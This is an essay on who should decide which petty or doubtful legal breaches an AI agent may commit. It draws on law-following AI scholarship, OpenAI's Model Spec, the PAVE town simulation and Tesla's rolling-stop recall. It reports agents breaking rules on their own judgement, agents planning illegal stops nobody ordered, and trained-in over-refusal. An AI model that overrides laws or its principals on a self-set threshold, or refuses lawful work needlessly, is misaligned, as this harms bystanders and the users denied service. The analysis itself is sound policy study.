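# Who decides which legal violations an AI agent may tolerate

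## What is a violation threshold, and why must someone set one?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions itself, such as filing forms, making payments or operating software. It can do things that would be illegal if a person did them, like missing a filing deadline, paying a supplier who is under sanctions, or copying files that its user has no right to copy. Some legal scholars therefore want developers, the companies that train AI models, to build "law-following AI", meaning agents that refuse illegal orders and avoid illegal means of carrying out lawful ones.

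A law-following agent still needs a rule for petty breaches and for unclear ones. People routinely break minor rules, often in front of police officers, and in many other cases even a good lawyer cannot say for certain whether an act is a breach. The agent's violation threshold is the rule that determines which actual or possible breaches of law it will go ahead with and which it will refuse. Whoever sets, interprets or changes that rule is an arbiter. Developers, regulators, courts and deployers (the firms and public bodies that put agents to work) all have a plausible claim to this role. They differ in their authority and in whom they answer to, and some of them are among the institutions that a law-following agent should restrain.

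### The case for law-following AI

*Law-Following AI*, a 2025 *Fordham Law Review* article by O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, gives the fullest statement of the proposal. They mean agents that can do anything a human expert can do in front of a computer, though they concede that a statute would need a looser definition. They worry about agents that are loyal only to their principal, the person or body they work for, and call them AI henchmen. A human official can refuse an unlawful order out of conscience or fear of prison, but an AI henchman has neither motive. So they want the law to place duties directly on AI agents and to require the people who build these agents to make them obey the law rigorously. They press this hardest for agents in government and for core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

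Earlier writers mostly imagined programmers translating statutes into code, a few rules at a time. O'Keefe and colleagues think language models have made this picture outdated. A model that can read a statute in English can also search for the relevant cases, reason about them and consult a lawyer when the question is hard.

*Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026), a report on a meeting of more than forty scholars in Cambridge, lists several advantages of tying an agent to law rather than to ethics. Democracies enact their laws, which gives legal constraints a better claim to bind people than moral principles from outside the law. Law comes from a short list of recognised sources and is more exact than most moral injunctions. There are also established procedures for settling disagreements about its meaning.

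These advantages belong to the law as enacted. They do not automatically extend to a list of exceptions that someone else has written, so once an AI agent is allowed to break some laws, it matters who decides which ones.

### Why its proponents stop short of perfect obedience

Proponents of law-following AI acknowledge that an agent's obedience would not be total. *Law-Following AI* ends with ten research questions, one of which asks which laws an agent should have to follow. The paper contrasts murder, and breaches of the Constitution by an agent acting for the state, with jaywalking, and suggests that making agents obey literally every law may well be too burdensome. Another question asks how rigorously an agent should follow the laws that do bind it, that is, when it should be capable of an action that it predicts may be unlawful. The paper's answer is "probably not 'never'", at least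 for some laws, because it can be hard to predict how a law will apply to a set of facts, nobody generally expects perfect compliance with every law, and legal systems probably need some disobedience in order to evolve.

Those few lines draw on an older literature, much of it about overcriminalization, the complaint that legislatures have made too many things illegal. Neil Gorsuch, a justice of the US Supreme Court, and Janie Nitze argued in *Over Ruled* (2024) that there is too much law. The legal philosopher Kent Greenawalt observed in 1985 that officials adopt rules broader than anyone expects to see enforced, because broad rules are easy to draft and administer. Van Doren, in *Automated Regulatory Enforcement*, gives the example of Interstate 270 in suburban Maryland, where the posted limit is 55 miles per hour and a driver who kept to it would risk being hit from behind. He suggests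 the name "optimal hypocrisy" for strict laws with limited enforcement. The law professor Tim Wu used the term "tolerated use" for copying that technically infringes copyright but that rights holders leave alone.

If legislators wrote a law expecting some leniency, a machine that removes that leniency changes the law without anyone amending it. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015), in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, warn against perfectly enforcing laws "created with implicit assumptions of leniency and discretion". They recommend deliberately conserving inefficiency, so an authority that automates one stage of enforcement (surveillance, finding guilt or punishment) should keep or add human judgement at another. In their workshop report, O'Keefe and colleagues raise the same worry about the GDPR, the European Union's data protection regulation. If regulators went from selective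 enforcement to comprehensive automated monitoring, they would start applying rules that they now rarely enforce, even where legislators never intended such aggressive use.

W. Robert Thomas, in an essay for the *Washington University Law Review*, goes further and argues that the state has a duty not to enforce its own law to the maximum. He sets aside unjust laws and staff shortages, which everybody accepts as excuses. Even without them, he thinks, at some point the money spent on catching the last offender would do more good elsewhere. He calls this the natural rate of illegality, after the economists' natural rate of unemployment. He also argues that maximal enforcement is oppressive, citing a Los Angeles police programme that contacted the people on its target list more than thirty times a week. Finally, he considers it self-defeating, since a state should want people to refrain from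 murder because it is wrong, but heavy enforcement teaches them to refrain for fear of arrest.

Not all of this applies to AI agents. Thomas is writing about the state, and a state's duty to leave some offences alone gives no offender permission to commit them. When an agent declines to arrange an illegal parking stop, the public spends nothing on policing and nobody is fined. So the complaint about waste doesn't apply, and neither does much of the complaint about oppression. Greenawalt's observation still applies, and it is enough to make the case. Where the drafters expected slack, literal obedience by millions of agents would produce a result that no legislature chose.

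Woodrow Hartzog, who led the work on conserving inefficiency, considers perfect prevention a bigger problem than perfect enforcement, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). A driver rushing a passenger to a hospital can break the speed limit and defend her decision afterwards. If the car refuses to exceed the limit, she can't make that choice, and her passenger may die. Law-following AI is a form of prevention, so this objection fully applies to it.

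Slack has also been abused. Thomas recalls that the US Department of Justice found the police in Ferguson, Missouri, enforcing jaywalking rules drastically and disproportionately against Black residents. When everybody breaks a rule, an officer can use it against anyone, and software that kept its users within the rule would remove that power. Universal obedience might also embarrass legislatures into repealing bad laws that they can neglect while violations are tolerated. Bart Custers, whom O'Keefe and colleagues cite, argues instead that perfect enforcement impedes the development of legal systems. Which effect would be larger is an open empirical question.

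On balance, the case for tolerating some violations is good when the breach is petty or when it is unclear whether the law was broken. It does not extend to fraud or falsified records, because nobody drafted those laws expecting people to ignore them. An arbiter can learn from this literature that the threshold should be above zero, but very little about how far above.

### Three settings

A threshold has at least three settings, which an arbiter can move separately.

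Scope is the list of laws that count. An arbiter could include all criminal and constitutional law and leave out parking ordinances or the laws of countries where the deployer does no business.

The probability threshold is how likely a breach must be before the agent refuses. A threshold of zero would make the agent useless, since nearly every commercial act carries some legal risk. The agent's estimate of that likelihood also depends on how it reads a statute. The workshop participants asked whether it should be a textualist, who keeps to the words, or a purposivist, who reads them according to their purpose. O'Keefe and colleagues consider letting the agent predict what a court would hold, though this method has its own problems.

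Seriousness is how grave a breach must be before the agent refuses, supposing that it is a breach.

A delivery firm might put an AI agent in charge of its routes and paperwork. The dispatcher might then ask it to schedule a two-minute stop in a no-parking zone, file a required report four days late, and alter records to hide that a driver has exceeded the legal limit on driving hours. Most people would accept the stop but be appalled by the altered records, because limits on driving hours exist to keep exhausted drivers off the road. Opinions about the late report would vary.

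The figures in the following illustration are invented. Seriousness runs from 0 to 100. The chance that the parking stop is a breach is only 60 percent because the city may exempt unloading. The last row is an awkward case similar to task (c). A driver says that one entry in his log is a mistake and asks for a correction, and the agent estimates a 15 percent chance that he is lying.

| Task | Probability of a breach | Seriousness | Refuse if probability is at least 20% and seriousness at least 10 | Refuse if probability × seriousness is at least 10 |
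|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Two-minute stop | 60% | 1 | Goes ahead | 0.6: goes ahead |
| (b) Report four days late | 100% | 5 | Goes ahead | 5: goes ahead |
| (c) Altered hours records | 99% | 80 | Refuses | 79.2: refuses |
| Correction of one log entry | 15% | 80 | Goes ahead | 12: refuses |

Under the rule with separate cutoffs, each setting can by itself determine whether the agent does a task. If the arbiter lowers the seriousness cutoff from 10 to 5, the agent refuses the late report as well. At a cutoff of 1, it also refuses the parking stop, unless the arbiter has taken parking out of scope. If the arbiter lowers the probability cutoff to 10 percent, the agent refuses the log correction.

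The other rule multiplies probability by seriousness, so a small chance of a grave violation counts for more than near certainty of a trivial one. A cautious lawyer reasons roughly this way. But the rule also stops a driver from correcting an honest mistake in the record, which then stays false.

A sensible threshold also has to compare the act with whatever lawful alternatives are left. Once the deadline for the report has passed, the firm is already in breach, and an agent that refuses to touch anything unlawful will make a report that is four days late even later. If the deadline is still ahead and the dispatcher merely wants to put the job off, the agent can lawfully file on time.

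Someone must also decide whether the agent scores violations separately or adds them up. Suppose the firm runs 200 vans and each makes 50 such stops a day, for a total of 10,000 stops with a score of 0.6 each. An agent that scores each stop separately will never refuse one, while an agent that adds the scores reaches the cutoff of 10 at the seventeenth stop of the morning. A parking ordinance that covers only single vehicles doesn't help in choosing between the two methods. Whoever wrote the seriousness scale had also made most of the decision before the agent estimated anything, because the result depends mostly on the scores of 1, 5 and 80.

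The same arithmetic explains why a threshold matters more than a single employee's discretion. A developer who builds tolerance for late reports into a widely used model is closer to legislating than to using discretion, because the decision applies to every deployer at once, while a clerk who overlooks a late report decides only one case.

### A threshold in a simulated town

Computer scientists have already built an agent with a numerical violation threshold. In *PAVE*, Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) wanted software characters that break rules only for good reason. They put ten characters, each run by a language model, into a small simulated town with streets, traffic signals and a café.

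Before a character breaks a rule, the model gives the situation a legitimacy score ℓ from 1 to 100. The score must take into account whether compliance would cause real harm, whether the violation is the smallest that would work, and whether some lawful action would achieve the same result. Each character also has a threshold τ on the same scale. If ℓ < τ, the character must comply, no matter how much it would gain or how small the risk of getting caught. If ℓ ≥ τ, the character may break the rule, and the model then weighs the remaining factors, such as the behaviour of bystanders.

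Yehia and colleagues tested the design by simulating a fire in the café. With OpenAI's GPT-4o as the model, the eight characters inside broke no traffic rules before the fire. During the fire, when a rule stood in their way, they chose to break it 81 percent of the time. In another scenario, characters who were fifteen minutes late for a meeting watched scripted jaywalkers cross against a red light, and copied them 4 percent of the time. When the researchers removed the gate but kept the rest of the reasoning, that figure rose to 39 percent, so the threshold was evidently preventing most of these violations.

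The researchers set the thresholds indirectly. They wrote the characters' personalities so as to get a good spread, and had GPT-4o infer a threshold from each. They also told the model to give cautious characters something like 60 to 85 and risk-takers 20 to 45. The resulting thresholds ran from 40, for a fashion designer who trusts her own judgement over rules, to 75, for a retired teacher who strongly respects them.

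In the log of one run, a character named Carlos Cooper, an AI scientist with a threshold of 65, flees a fire by going the wrong way along a one-way street. By the time he is twelve tiles from the fire, his legitimacy score has fallen to 68, but he keeps going because it is still above his threshold. With the pharmacist's threshold of 70, he would have had to obey the street sign at that score, and the two thresholds differ because of a line or two of character description.

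Yehia and colleagues also placed scripted traffic officers at some junctions to represent human authority. There, the GPT-4o characters followed the officers' instructions 94 percent of the time, even though their legitimacy scores exceeded their thresholds. A person with authority at the scene can apparently override whoever set the threshold beforehand.

PAVE is evidence that the mechanism works in a toy setting, but it doesn't support any particular threshold. The town's rules are few and perfectly clear, so no character has to wonder whether an act is illegal. PAVE's score also measures how good the reason is for breaking a rule, which the delivery firm's table leaves out. For example, a van blocking a bus lane while its driver helps an injured cyclist has a better excuse than one blocking it to save two minutes. An arbiter for real agents might well want to include the quality of the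 reason as a further setting.

### Fifty-two programmers and one speed limit

In PAVE the designers knew that they were building a threshold. An older experiment shows that people who merely implement a rule set one too, whether or not they notice. Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog, John Nelson and Gregory Conti, three of them at the US Military Academy at West Point, gave 52 programmers the job of automating a speed limit. They presented the results in 2013 under the title *Do Robots Dream of Electric Laws?*

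Speeding seems like the easiest law to automate because the driver's state of mind is irrelevant and the only question is whether one number exceeds another. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) describes an experiment in which third-year computer science students had two weeks to write a program that would find speeding violations and issue mock tickets. They received speed data from the on-board computer of a commuter's Toyota Prius and a realistic set of speed limits for the route. The researchers divided the students into three groups and told one to implement "the letter of the law". Other programmers had fuller guidance, including a written specification that a computer scientist and an attorney had checked for accuracy.

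The programmers each worked alone on the same hour-long drive. *Strict-ish liability?*, a commentary on the Oxford philosophy blog Practical Ethics, reports that some programs issued no tickets, while others issued one for every sensor reading above the limit. If a sensor takes a reading every second, five minutes of speeding counts as 300 offences under that approach, but as one offence if the programmer treats consecutive readings as a single event. Lawmakers had never needed to specify in the statute which count is right, because no officer with a speed gun could take 300 readings. The programmers also had to choose between enforcing the letter of the law and its intent, which might mean forgiving small excesses. One practical reason to forgive some of them was that the car had exceeded the limit on hilly stretches even with its cruise control set exactly to it.

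The programmers were students without legal training, and a professional team with a lawyer would surely have produced a narrower spread. The researchers acknowledged this and recommended careful specifications and rigorous testing. But someone still has to choose the threshold. A specification narrows the spread because its author has already decided what counts as one offence and how much excess to forgive, and the programmers copy those decisions. Robohub reports that the researchers cautioned against leaving the coding of law to outside contractors, because details that look minor require decisions by someone with rule-making authority. When the researchers later asked the programmers whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all but one said no, and the remaining one wanted a secret exemption for herself.

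Such thresholds already exist. Hartzog and colleagues note that red-light cameras often allow a grace period of 0.1 to 0.2 seconds before they record a violation. According to Ars Technica, most police officers tolerate speeds five to ten miles per hour over the limit. At the 2013 conference, session moderator Harry Surden pointed to the tax program TurboTax, whose makers have to settle many doubtful points of tax law and whose answers the Internal Revenue Service accepts more or less without question. Carmakers had to decide how strictly self-driving software should follow the traffic code, and AI developers now publish written specifications of how their models should behave. The people in charge could not have avoided any of these decisions by declining to make them. A program without a stated tolerance has a tolerance of zero, or whatever tolerance its programmer or training happened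 to leave in it.

### Five tests for an arbiter

Someone will set the threshold regardless, so the candidates for setting it need to be compared. The five tests used to compare them draw on three bodies of work in political science.

The first question is who authorized the arbiter to decide, and by what procedure. Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished legitimacy based on the participation of the governed from legitimacy based on good results. Authorization concerns participation. A regulator acting under a statute can trace its power back to voters, whereas a delivery firm can trace its power over the agent to a contract with a software supplier. That contract entitles the firm to use the software, but it is a poor basis for deciding which road laws the agent must obey.

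A threshold is public if outsiders can find out what it is. Mark Bovens defined accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, which can ask questions, pass judgement and impose consequences. A forum can't question a threshold it hasn't seen. However, publishing the threshold can turn it into the new limit. Once drivers know that the police tolerate speeding by up to ten miles per hour, the limit is in practice ten miles per hour higher, and a firm that knows its agent will file reports up to a week late has gained an extra week. A partial solution is to publish the general rule and who set it, but disclose the exact cutoffs only to the forum.

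The affected outsiders must also be able to contest the threshold. The cyclist who has to swerve around the parked van has no contract with the delivery firm or the developer, and neither does the family in the car ahead of an exhausted driver. Bovens's forum is of little use to these people unless they can reach it. The 2013 conference discussed a comparable case, YouTube's automatic copyright takedowns, which often remove legitimate videos. Surden advised making an appeal as easy as a takedown.

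An arbiter is independent if it is not one of those the agent should restrain. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss describe regulatory capture as the process by which an industry, through its own intent and action, repeatedly turns regulation away from the public interest and toward its own. They also ask for evidence before anyone alleges capture. A lenient threshold alone is not evidence, since the public may want leniency about two-minute stops. The delivery firm more clearly lacks independence, even without capture by an outside industry, because it profits from every relaxed setting and its interest in the hours records directly conflicts with that of everyone else on the road.

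Finally, an arbiter has to understand both the law and the software, and work at the speed and scale of agents. This competence belongs to the side of legitimacy that Scharpf tied to results. The delivery firm's vans make 10,000 stops a day. A public body that needs six months to answer one question cannot rule on individual stops, but it could set the cutoff that governs them all.

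## Should the AI developer decide?

Developers already set an agent's threshold for breaking rules through the way they train it. Some also publish specifications for how their models should behave, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* that companies often choose the principles in these documents out of public view and with too little public input. OpenAI has at least described how it writes and revises the Model Spec, so its rule on legal compliance is a good example for tracing how a written rule affects a model's behaviour.

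### OpenAI's rule on obeying the law

The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has a short section headed "Comply with applicable laws". In it, OpenAI instructs the model to "operate within applicable legal constraints", which include local law wherever OpenAI offers a local version. Most of the section is about information. If a country's law forces the model to leave something out of an answer, the model must tell the user what kind of information is missing and why. OpenAI doesn't mention petty or doubtful breaches there and gives no worked examples, although most of the neighbouring rules have several.

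The February 2025 version was stricter. OpenAI (2025) wrote that the model "must not engage in illegal activity", whether by producing illegal content or by taking illegal actions directly. The first version, from May 2024, also ruled out promoting or facilitating illegal activity, according to the blogger thezvi in *On OpenAI's Model Spec*. By 2025 OpenAI covered the facilitation of crime in a separate rule. Between February and October, OpenAI changed "must not" to "should" and removed the words about taking illegal actions, which matter most for agents. That looks like a relaxation, though the commentary around the new text suggests that OpenAI was mainly thinking about countries that restrict what a chatbot may display.

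Neither 2025 version makes an exception for trivial breaches. If the delivery firm's agent applied either one literally, it would refuse the two-minute stop wherever it was sure the city bans stopping, and it might refuse to handle the overdue report at all. No delivery firm would pay for such an agent, so a working threshold must come from outside this text.

### The chain of command

OpenAI ranks instructions by who gave them, in what it calls a chain of command. "Root" rules are at the top, and nobody can override them in a conversation. "System" rules come next, and only OpenAI can set or change them. The instructions of deployers (whom OpenAI calls developers) rank third, followed by those of users and then by default guidelines that the model can drop if the context suggests it. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher one. In one of OpenAI's examples, a deployer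 sets up a library assistant and permits it to print any book in full. If a user then asks for a children's story, the model should still refuse, because respecting copyright is a root rule.

The rule on complying with laws is a system rule. The delivery firm is a deployer and its dispatcher is a user, so neither can instruct the agent to disregard the limits on driving hours. They can't persuade it to do so either, because OpenAI wants the model to generally refuse to argue about how higher rules apply to it. This closes a loophole, but it may also hinder an honest dispatcher who points out that the city exempts unloading, if the model treats this as an argument rather than as information.

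OpenAI can still change the rule. It can override system rules by inserting messages into a conversation, and the deployer may never see them. OpenAI says it has the system level because some rules need to vary with the product or the user's age. In February 2025, however, the rule on laws was at what was then the highest level. OpenAI promises to be open about significant adaptations to a model's behaviour, but the promise covers its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT, and a delivery firm would more likely buy access to the bare model. The same blogger, thezvi, remarked in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever controls the top of the chain can change everything beneath it.

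Any OpenAI employee can comment on the Model Spec or propose changes, according to the company's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). Dozens of people have written parts of it, with input from research, product, policy, legal and communications staff. Final approval rests with "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" rather than one executive. OpenAI reports that its staff often reach consensus once they write the trade-offs down precisely. But the process is internal, and outsiders who want a different threshold for tolerating legal violations can only send feedback.

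The agent should also do no more than refuse. OpenAI forbids its models to enforce the law, for instance by whistleblowing. If the agent declines to alter the drivers' hours, the dispatcher can alter them by hand, and the agent will tell nobody. OpenAI applies a separate, much higher threshold to its own reporting. It monitors use automatically and, after human review, may refer a case to the police if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm or another severe risk to public safety.

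### How a sentence becomes a threshold

One sentence about legal constraints isn't enough to teach a model a threshold, so developers usually start by adding examples. OpenAI writes a few short requests, often hard borderline cases, each with a good and a bad response. In one example, a user asks how to copy a doctor's signature to speed up an insurance claim. The model should refuse and suggest other ways to speed up the claim. A model that has learned from this example would probably also refuse to alter the hours records, because the cases are similar, but the example would be little help with a parking stop.

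A developer's examples can also settle legal questions that nobody raised. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI had the model refuse to write an advertisement for a Brooklyn roommate that excluded white people, but write one that excluded parents. OpenAI treated these as questions about hateful and abusive language. American housing law protects families with children as well as racial groups, though lawyers can argue about how far it applies to choosing a roommate. Whoever wrote the example decided, perhaps without noticing, that the model should go ahead despite a possible violation.

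Next, graders, who Kolt and colleagues say include both people and other AI models, apply the rules and examples to thousands of the model's answers. Developers use the grades to adjust the model so that it produces more high-scoring answers. A model that learns only to avoid violations will learn to decline almost everything, so OpenAI also counts needless refusals as failures. For example, if a shopkeeper asks about common shoplifting methods so that he can watch for them, a flat refusal breaks the Model Spec.

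A simplified example with invented numbers shows how scoring determines the level of legal risk at which an agent refuses a task. The grader awards 1 point for completing a lawful task, deducts b points for a breach, and gives 0 for a refusal. If the probability that a task is illegal is p, going ahead earns (1 − p) − bp points on average, which is better than refusing when p is less than 1/(1 + b). With a penalty of 4 points, an agent that maximises its score refuses once the risk exceeds 20 percent.

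Suppose customers then complain about overcautious agents, and the developer starts deducting 1 point for refusing a lawful task. A refusal now scores −(1 − p) on average, so the agent goes ahead whenever p is less than 2/(2 + b). With the same penalty for breaches, the cutoff rises to 33 percent.

| Penalty for a breach | Agent refuses above this probability | The same, once needless refusals cost 1 point |
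|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 20% | 33% |
| 9 points | 10% | 18% |
| 19 points | 5% | 10% |

In the delivery firm's log correction, the agent estimated a 15 percent chance that the driver was lying. With a penalty of 9 points, it would refuse to make the correction before the change but would make it afterwards, even though nobody had edited the published rule.

The overdue report also raises the question of seriousness. It is certainly late, so an agent scored this way would refuse if the grader considered lateness a breach. A grader who has seen the forged signature but no late filings might mark it either way, or miss the problem. If graders generally overlook late filings, the agent learns to tolerate them, and the developer has set a cutoff for seriousness without writing it down.

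In real training, graders rarely know p, and a model may learn something other than how to maximise its score. OpenAI says its models can depart from the Model Spec because training may lag behind a revision, accidentally teach the wrong behaviour or fail to cover every situation, and because a model may give the right answers in training for reasons that lead to wrong answers elsewhere. OpenAI also acknowledges that the document leaves out parts of the training process and some internal policy distinctions. To work out the threshold, an outsider would need the graders' instructions, the relative penalties and the test results, or would have to give the agent many tasks and record what it did.

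### Testing models against their makers' rules

*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Stanford and Virginia Tech, tries the second approach on model specifications in general. It starts from the modest requirement that a company's model should satisfy the company's own rules when the company's own model is the judge. The researchers split three specifications into separate statements: 46 from OpenAI, 49 from Anthropic's 2023 constitution and 23 from rules Google had published for Sparrow, an older chatbot. For each statement, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 invented situations to test it, then wrote requests to fit them. The researchers kept 20 requests per statement, 2,360 in all, and checked a small random sample by hand. Each company's model then answered the requests written for that company's rules and judged whether its own answers complied.

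Anthropic's models complied in 81.6 percent of cases, OpenAI's in 75.9 percent and Google's in 64 percent. The scores changed little when the researchers instead averaged the verdicts of judges from all three companies, which makes it less likely that the results came from models' bias in their own favor.

These figures don't measure misbehaviour in daily use, because the researchers deliberately selected requests that drew a range of good and bad answers. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better. Each company's models were tested against that company's own rules, so the results aren't directly comparable across companies. The test also covered what models write in reply to a request, whereas the delivery firm cares about what its agent does. It is still a useful check on the idea that publishing a rule puts it into effect, since OpenAI's own model rated about a quarter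 of the OpenAI answers as breaking OpenAI's rules.

Ahmed and colleagues also found a case in which the grading was at fault. OpenAI had told its models to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give only generic advice with a disclaimer. Several models responded to an emergency with instructions for CPR, and the judges marked them down for being too specific. A company that used such a judge in training would teach its model to withhold first-aid instructions. A grader that applied a rule about legal constraints too literally could do similar damage, for example by penalising an agent that files a late report when the only alternative is to file it even later.

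*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, March 2026) presents OpenAI's own evaluation suite, which tests as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible with a few representative scenarios each. OpenAI reports broad improvement from older models to newer ones, and attributes a small part of it to judging old models by recent rules. But even a perfect score would only mean that the model does what OpenAI's graders expect, and outsiders would still have to find out what that is in a case such as a late report.

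### Whether the law's legitimacy passes to the company

O'Keefe and colleagues consider law a more legitimate guide for AI than values from outside the law. Kolt and colleagues add that democratic law ideally comes from transparent, publicly accountable processes, and that the political community recognises the rules governing those processes. The private corporations that build most AI have nothing comparable. Kolt and colleagues call legal alignment a "lower bound", to which developers can add ethical demands.

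A violation threshold above zero lets the agent fall below the bound set by law. The company then chooses which of the legislature's decisions the agent must follow. Kolt and colleagues point out that someone also has to choose which jurisdiction's law applies, and they ask who has the authority to do so, naming legislators, courts, developers and users as possibilities. The same question arises for every setting of the threshold.

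How much of the law's legitimacy an exception keeps depends on where it comes from. If the parking ordinance allows five minutes for unloading, an agent that makes the two-minute stop is applying the law, and the developer has decided nothing. If the transport agency has announced that it won't pursue reports less than a week late, a developer who copies that tolerance can point to a decision by officials with a statutory mandate. But if late filings go through only because a grader never penalised them, the exception is a company value like any other, and it has none of the law's legitimacy because no lawmaker or official had any part in it.

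A developer arguably needs no special authority to leave parking rules out of an agent's training, as long as the customer decides whether to break them. Carmakers sell cars that can exceed every speed limit in the country, and word processors can be used to forge logbooks, but the customer answers for how he uses these products. The same reasoning applies when a dispatcher orders an agent to make an illegal stop. But if the dispatcher only asks for every parcel to arrive by noon and the agent plans forty illegal stops, he hasn't decided to break the law. The developer's choice of which violations the agent tolerates may then be the only judgement anyone made about those stops.

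OpenAI seems to feel some of this discomfort. It says it doesn't want models to choose which instructions to obey based on its view of what is good for society, because OpenAI would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". Deciding which laws are important enough to obey comes close to that.

Legislatures have started to name some crimes themselves. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act and New York's RAISE Act both refer to the risk that an advanced model engages in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Kolt and colleagues count this as some support for legal alignment. But it doesn't help much in setting a threshold, because hardly anyone would want an agent to tolerate those crimes. The difficult choices are about breaches that legislatures are unlikely to list.

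### What speaks for developers

The developer's best claim to decide is that only the company holding a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can retrain it. A regulator or a court can write a threshold, but someone at the developer has to turn it into examples and penalties, and will make choices in the process, as the programmers with the speed limit did. Developers will therefore be involved whoever else is. The claim is weaker for models whose weights are public, such as several from Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, because anyone with enough hardware can retrain them and remove the developer's threshold.

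Uniformity is another argument for letting developers decide. The 52 programmers produced widely different ways of enforcing one speed limit, whereas a developer can treat every firm that uses its model the same. A haulier can't gain an edge by writing laxer instructions than its competitors if it can't change the developer's threshold. It could switch to a developer with a more tolerant model, so the uniformity covers only one developer's customers.

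Developers can also change their rules faster than most legislatures could revise a statute. OpenAI usually writes its behaviour specification up to three months ahead. After the October 2025 version, it announced another in December with special rules for teenagers (*Updating our Model Spec with teen protections*, 2025).

A developer can even withhold a whole model. For example, OpenAI's Model Spec makes staying in scope a root rule. The agent and its user should agree on what the agent may do, and the agent must then keep to it even if going further seems to be in the user's interest. If a new model kept breaking this rule in tests, OpenAI could withhold it from all its customers before any of them came to harm, which no other arbiter could do as easily. But OpenAI would also have written the rule, run the tests and decided what counted as a pass. A company under more commercial pressure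 could release the model despite the same results.

Finally, a supervisor would have few developers to watch. Ahmed and colleagues covered 16 models from only six developers, and a supervisor who understood how those six set their thresholds would understand many agents. Checking each delivery firm separately would take a much larger staff. This supports requiring developers to apply a threshold under supervision, but it doesn't show that they should choose the threshold.

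### The five tests

OpenAI can cite its contracts with customers and some consultation as authorization. In pilot studies, about 1,000 people reviewed model behaviour and proposed rules, and their reactions led to some changes, according to OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025). OpenAI admitted that the studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. Such consultation can improve a rule, but the participants could not reject one. The contracts also leave out the people who share the road with the delivery firm's drivers, since they have never agreed to OpenAI's terms of use.

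The Model Spec only partly passes the test of publicity. Anyone may read, copy and reuse it, and OpenAI publishes each version, so an outsider can compare the wording from February with that from October. That is more than most firms disclose about their internal rules. However, in February 2025 OpenAI stopped promising a blog post for every update, so people have to check for changes themselves. The text also omits the probability and seriousness cutoffs that a transport agency would need to work out how an agent handles late reports.

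Contesting a threshold is harder still. Suppose the agent accepts a false correction to a driver's log, and the driver later falls asleep at the wheel and hits a family's car. The family may be able to sue someone, and they can send OpenAI feedback. But OpenAI doesn't have to explain why its model tolerated that degree of risk, and nobody outside the company can order it to change the threshold because of a complaint. This is not accountability under Bovens's definition, because the forum can neither demand an answer nor impose consequences.

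The developer is not independent either. One of the three goals in OpenAI's Model Spec is to maintain OpenAI's license to operate by "protecting it from legal and reputational harm". A company worried about its reputation would probably be very strict about forged records and other things that look bad in court. It has less reason to care about a late report that nobody will trace back to the model, and good reason to allow it, because its paying customer wants the job done. A threshold set this way would depend on the legal and reputational risk to the developer, which can differ greatly from the harm to other people. The developer could also break the law itself, since it has to obey copyright, privacy and competition law and can use its own agents for tasks that those laws restrict.

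Developers' strongest qualification is competence, though they know far more about software than about local law or the circumstances of a particular job. OpenAI notes that a model can rely only on what it can observe in the interaction, and rarely knows the user's full situation or what safeguards exist elsewhere. The delivery firm knows whether the van was unloading and whether a second clerk checks the logs, but OpenAI has to choose a threshold without knowing either.

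A bad choice is also easy to exploit. A driver who wants to hide his hours from human clerks has to deceive each of them separately, and some are suspicious. If a widely used model accepts a certain excuse for correcting a log entry, it will probably accept the same excuse at every haulage firm that uses it, and drivers can tell each other which excuse works.

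## What happened when carmakers chose which traffic laws their software could break?

Carmakers had to decide when their software could break the law years before most AI developers did, and a regulator could object to their decisions. In the United States, a carmaker that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety. In some of these reports, the company specifies when its software would break a traffic law, in far more detail than OpenAI gives in its Model Spec.

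### Tesla's rolling stops

In October 2020, Tesla sent a new version of its "Full Self-Driving (Beta)" software to a limited group of customers. The software steers, brakes and accelerates while the driver supervises. The update let it roll through an all-way stop, a junction with a stop sign on every approach, without halting.

Tesla listed seven conditions for rolling through a stop sign in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022). The driver had to have switched the function on, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 miles per hour. Every road into the junction needed a speed limit of 30 miles per hour or less. The car also needed a clear view and had to detect no relevant moving cars, pedestrians or cyclists nearby. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

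The Drive pointed out that most states require a full stop, so a rolling stop was almost certainly illegal. An agent that decided only by whether an action's probability of being illegal exceeded a cutoff would never have made one. Tesla set conditions on speed, visibility and the absence of other people to keep the violation minor, much as a careful driver would on an empty street. But the car could act only on what it detected. If it missed a cyclist, it would treat a dangerous violation as harmless, and other cars running the same software could make the same mistake.

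The public learned of this threshold from a Tesla menu, where drivers who picked the "Average" or "Assertive" profile read that the car "may perform rolling stops". The function drew attention on social media, and NHTSA then raised questions with Tesla, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Tesla met the agency's staff on 10 and 19 January 2022 and agreed to a recall on 20 January. The recall covered 53,822 cars, and Tesla planned to disable the function through an over-the-air software update from early February.

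Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said "there were no safety issues" because the car slowed to about two miles per hour and continued only if the way was clear. Tesla knew of no collisions or injuries, but only a few thousand cars had the software until the end of September 2021, which weakens that evidence. NHTSA answered that federal law forbids selling vehicles with unreasonably dangerous defects, "including intentional design choices that are unsafe", so Tesla could not defend the function by showing that it worked as designed.

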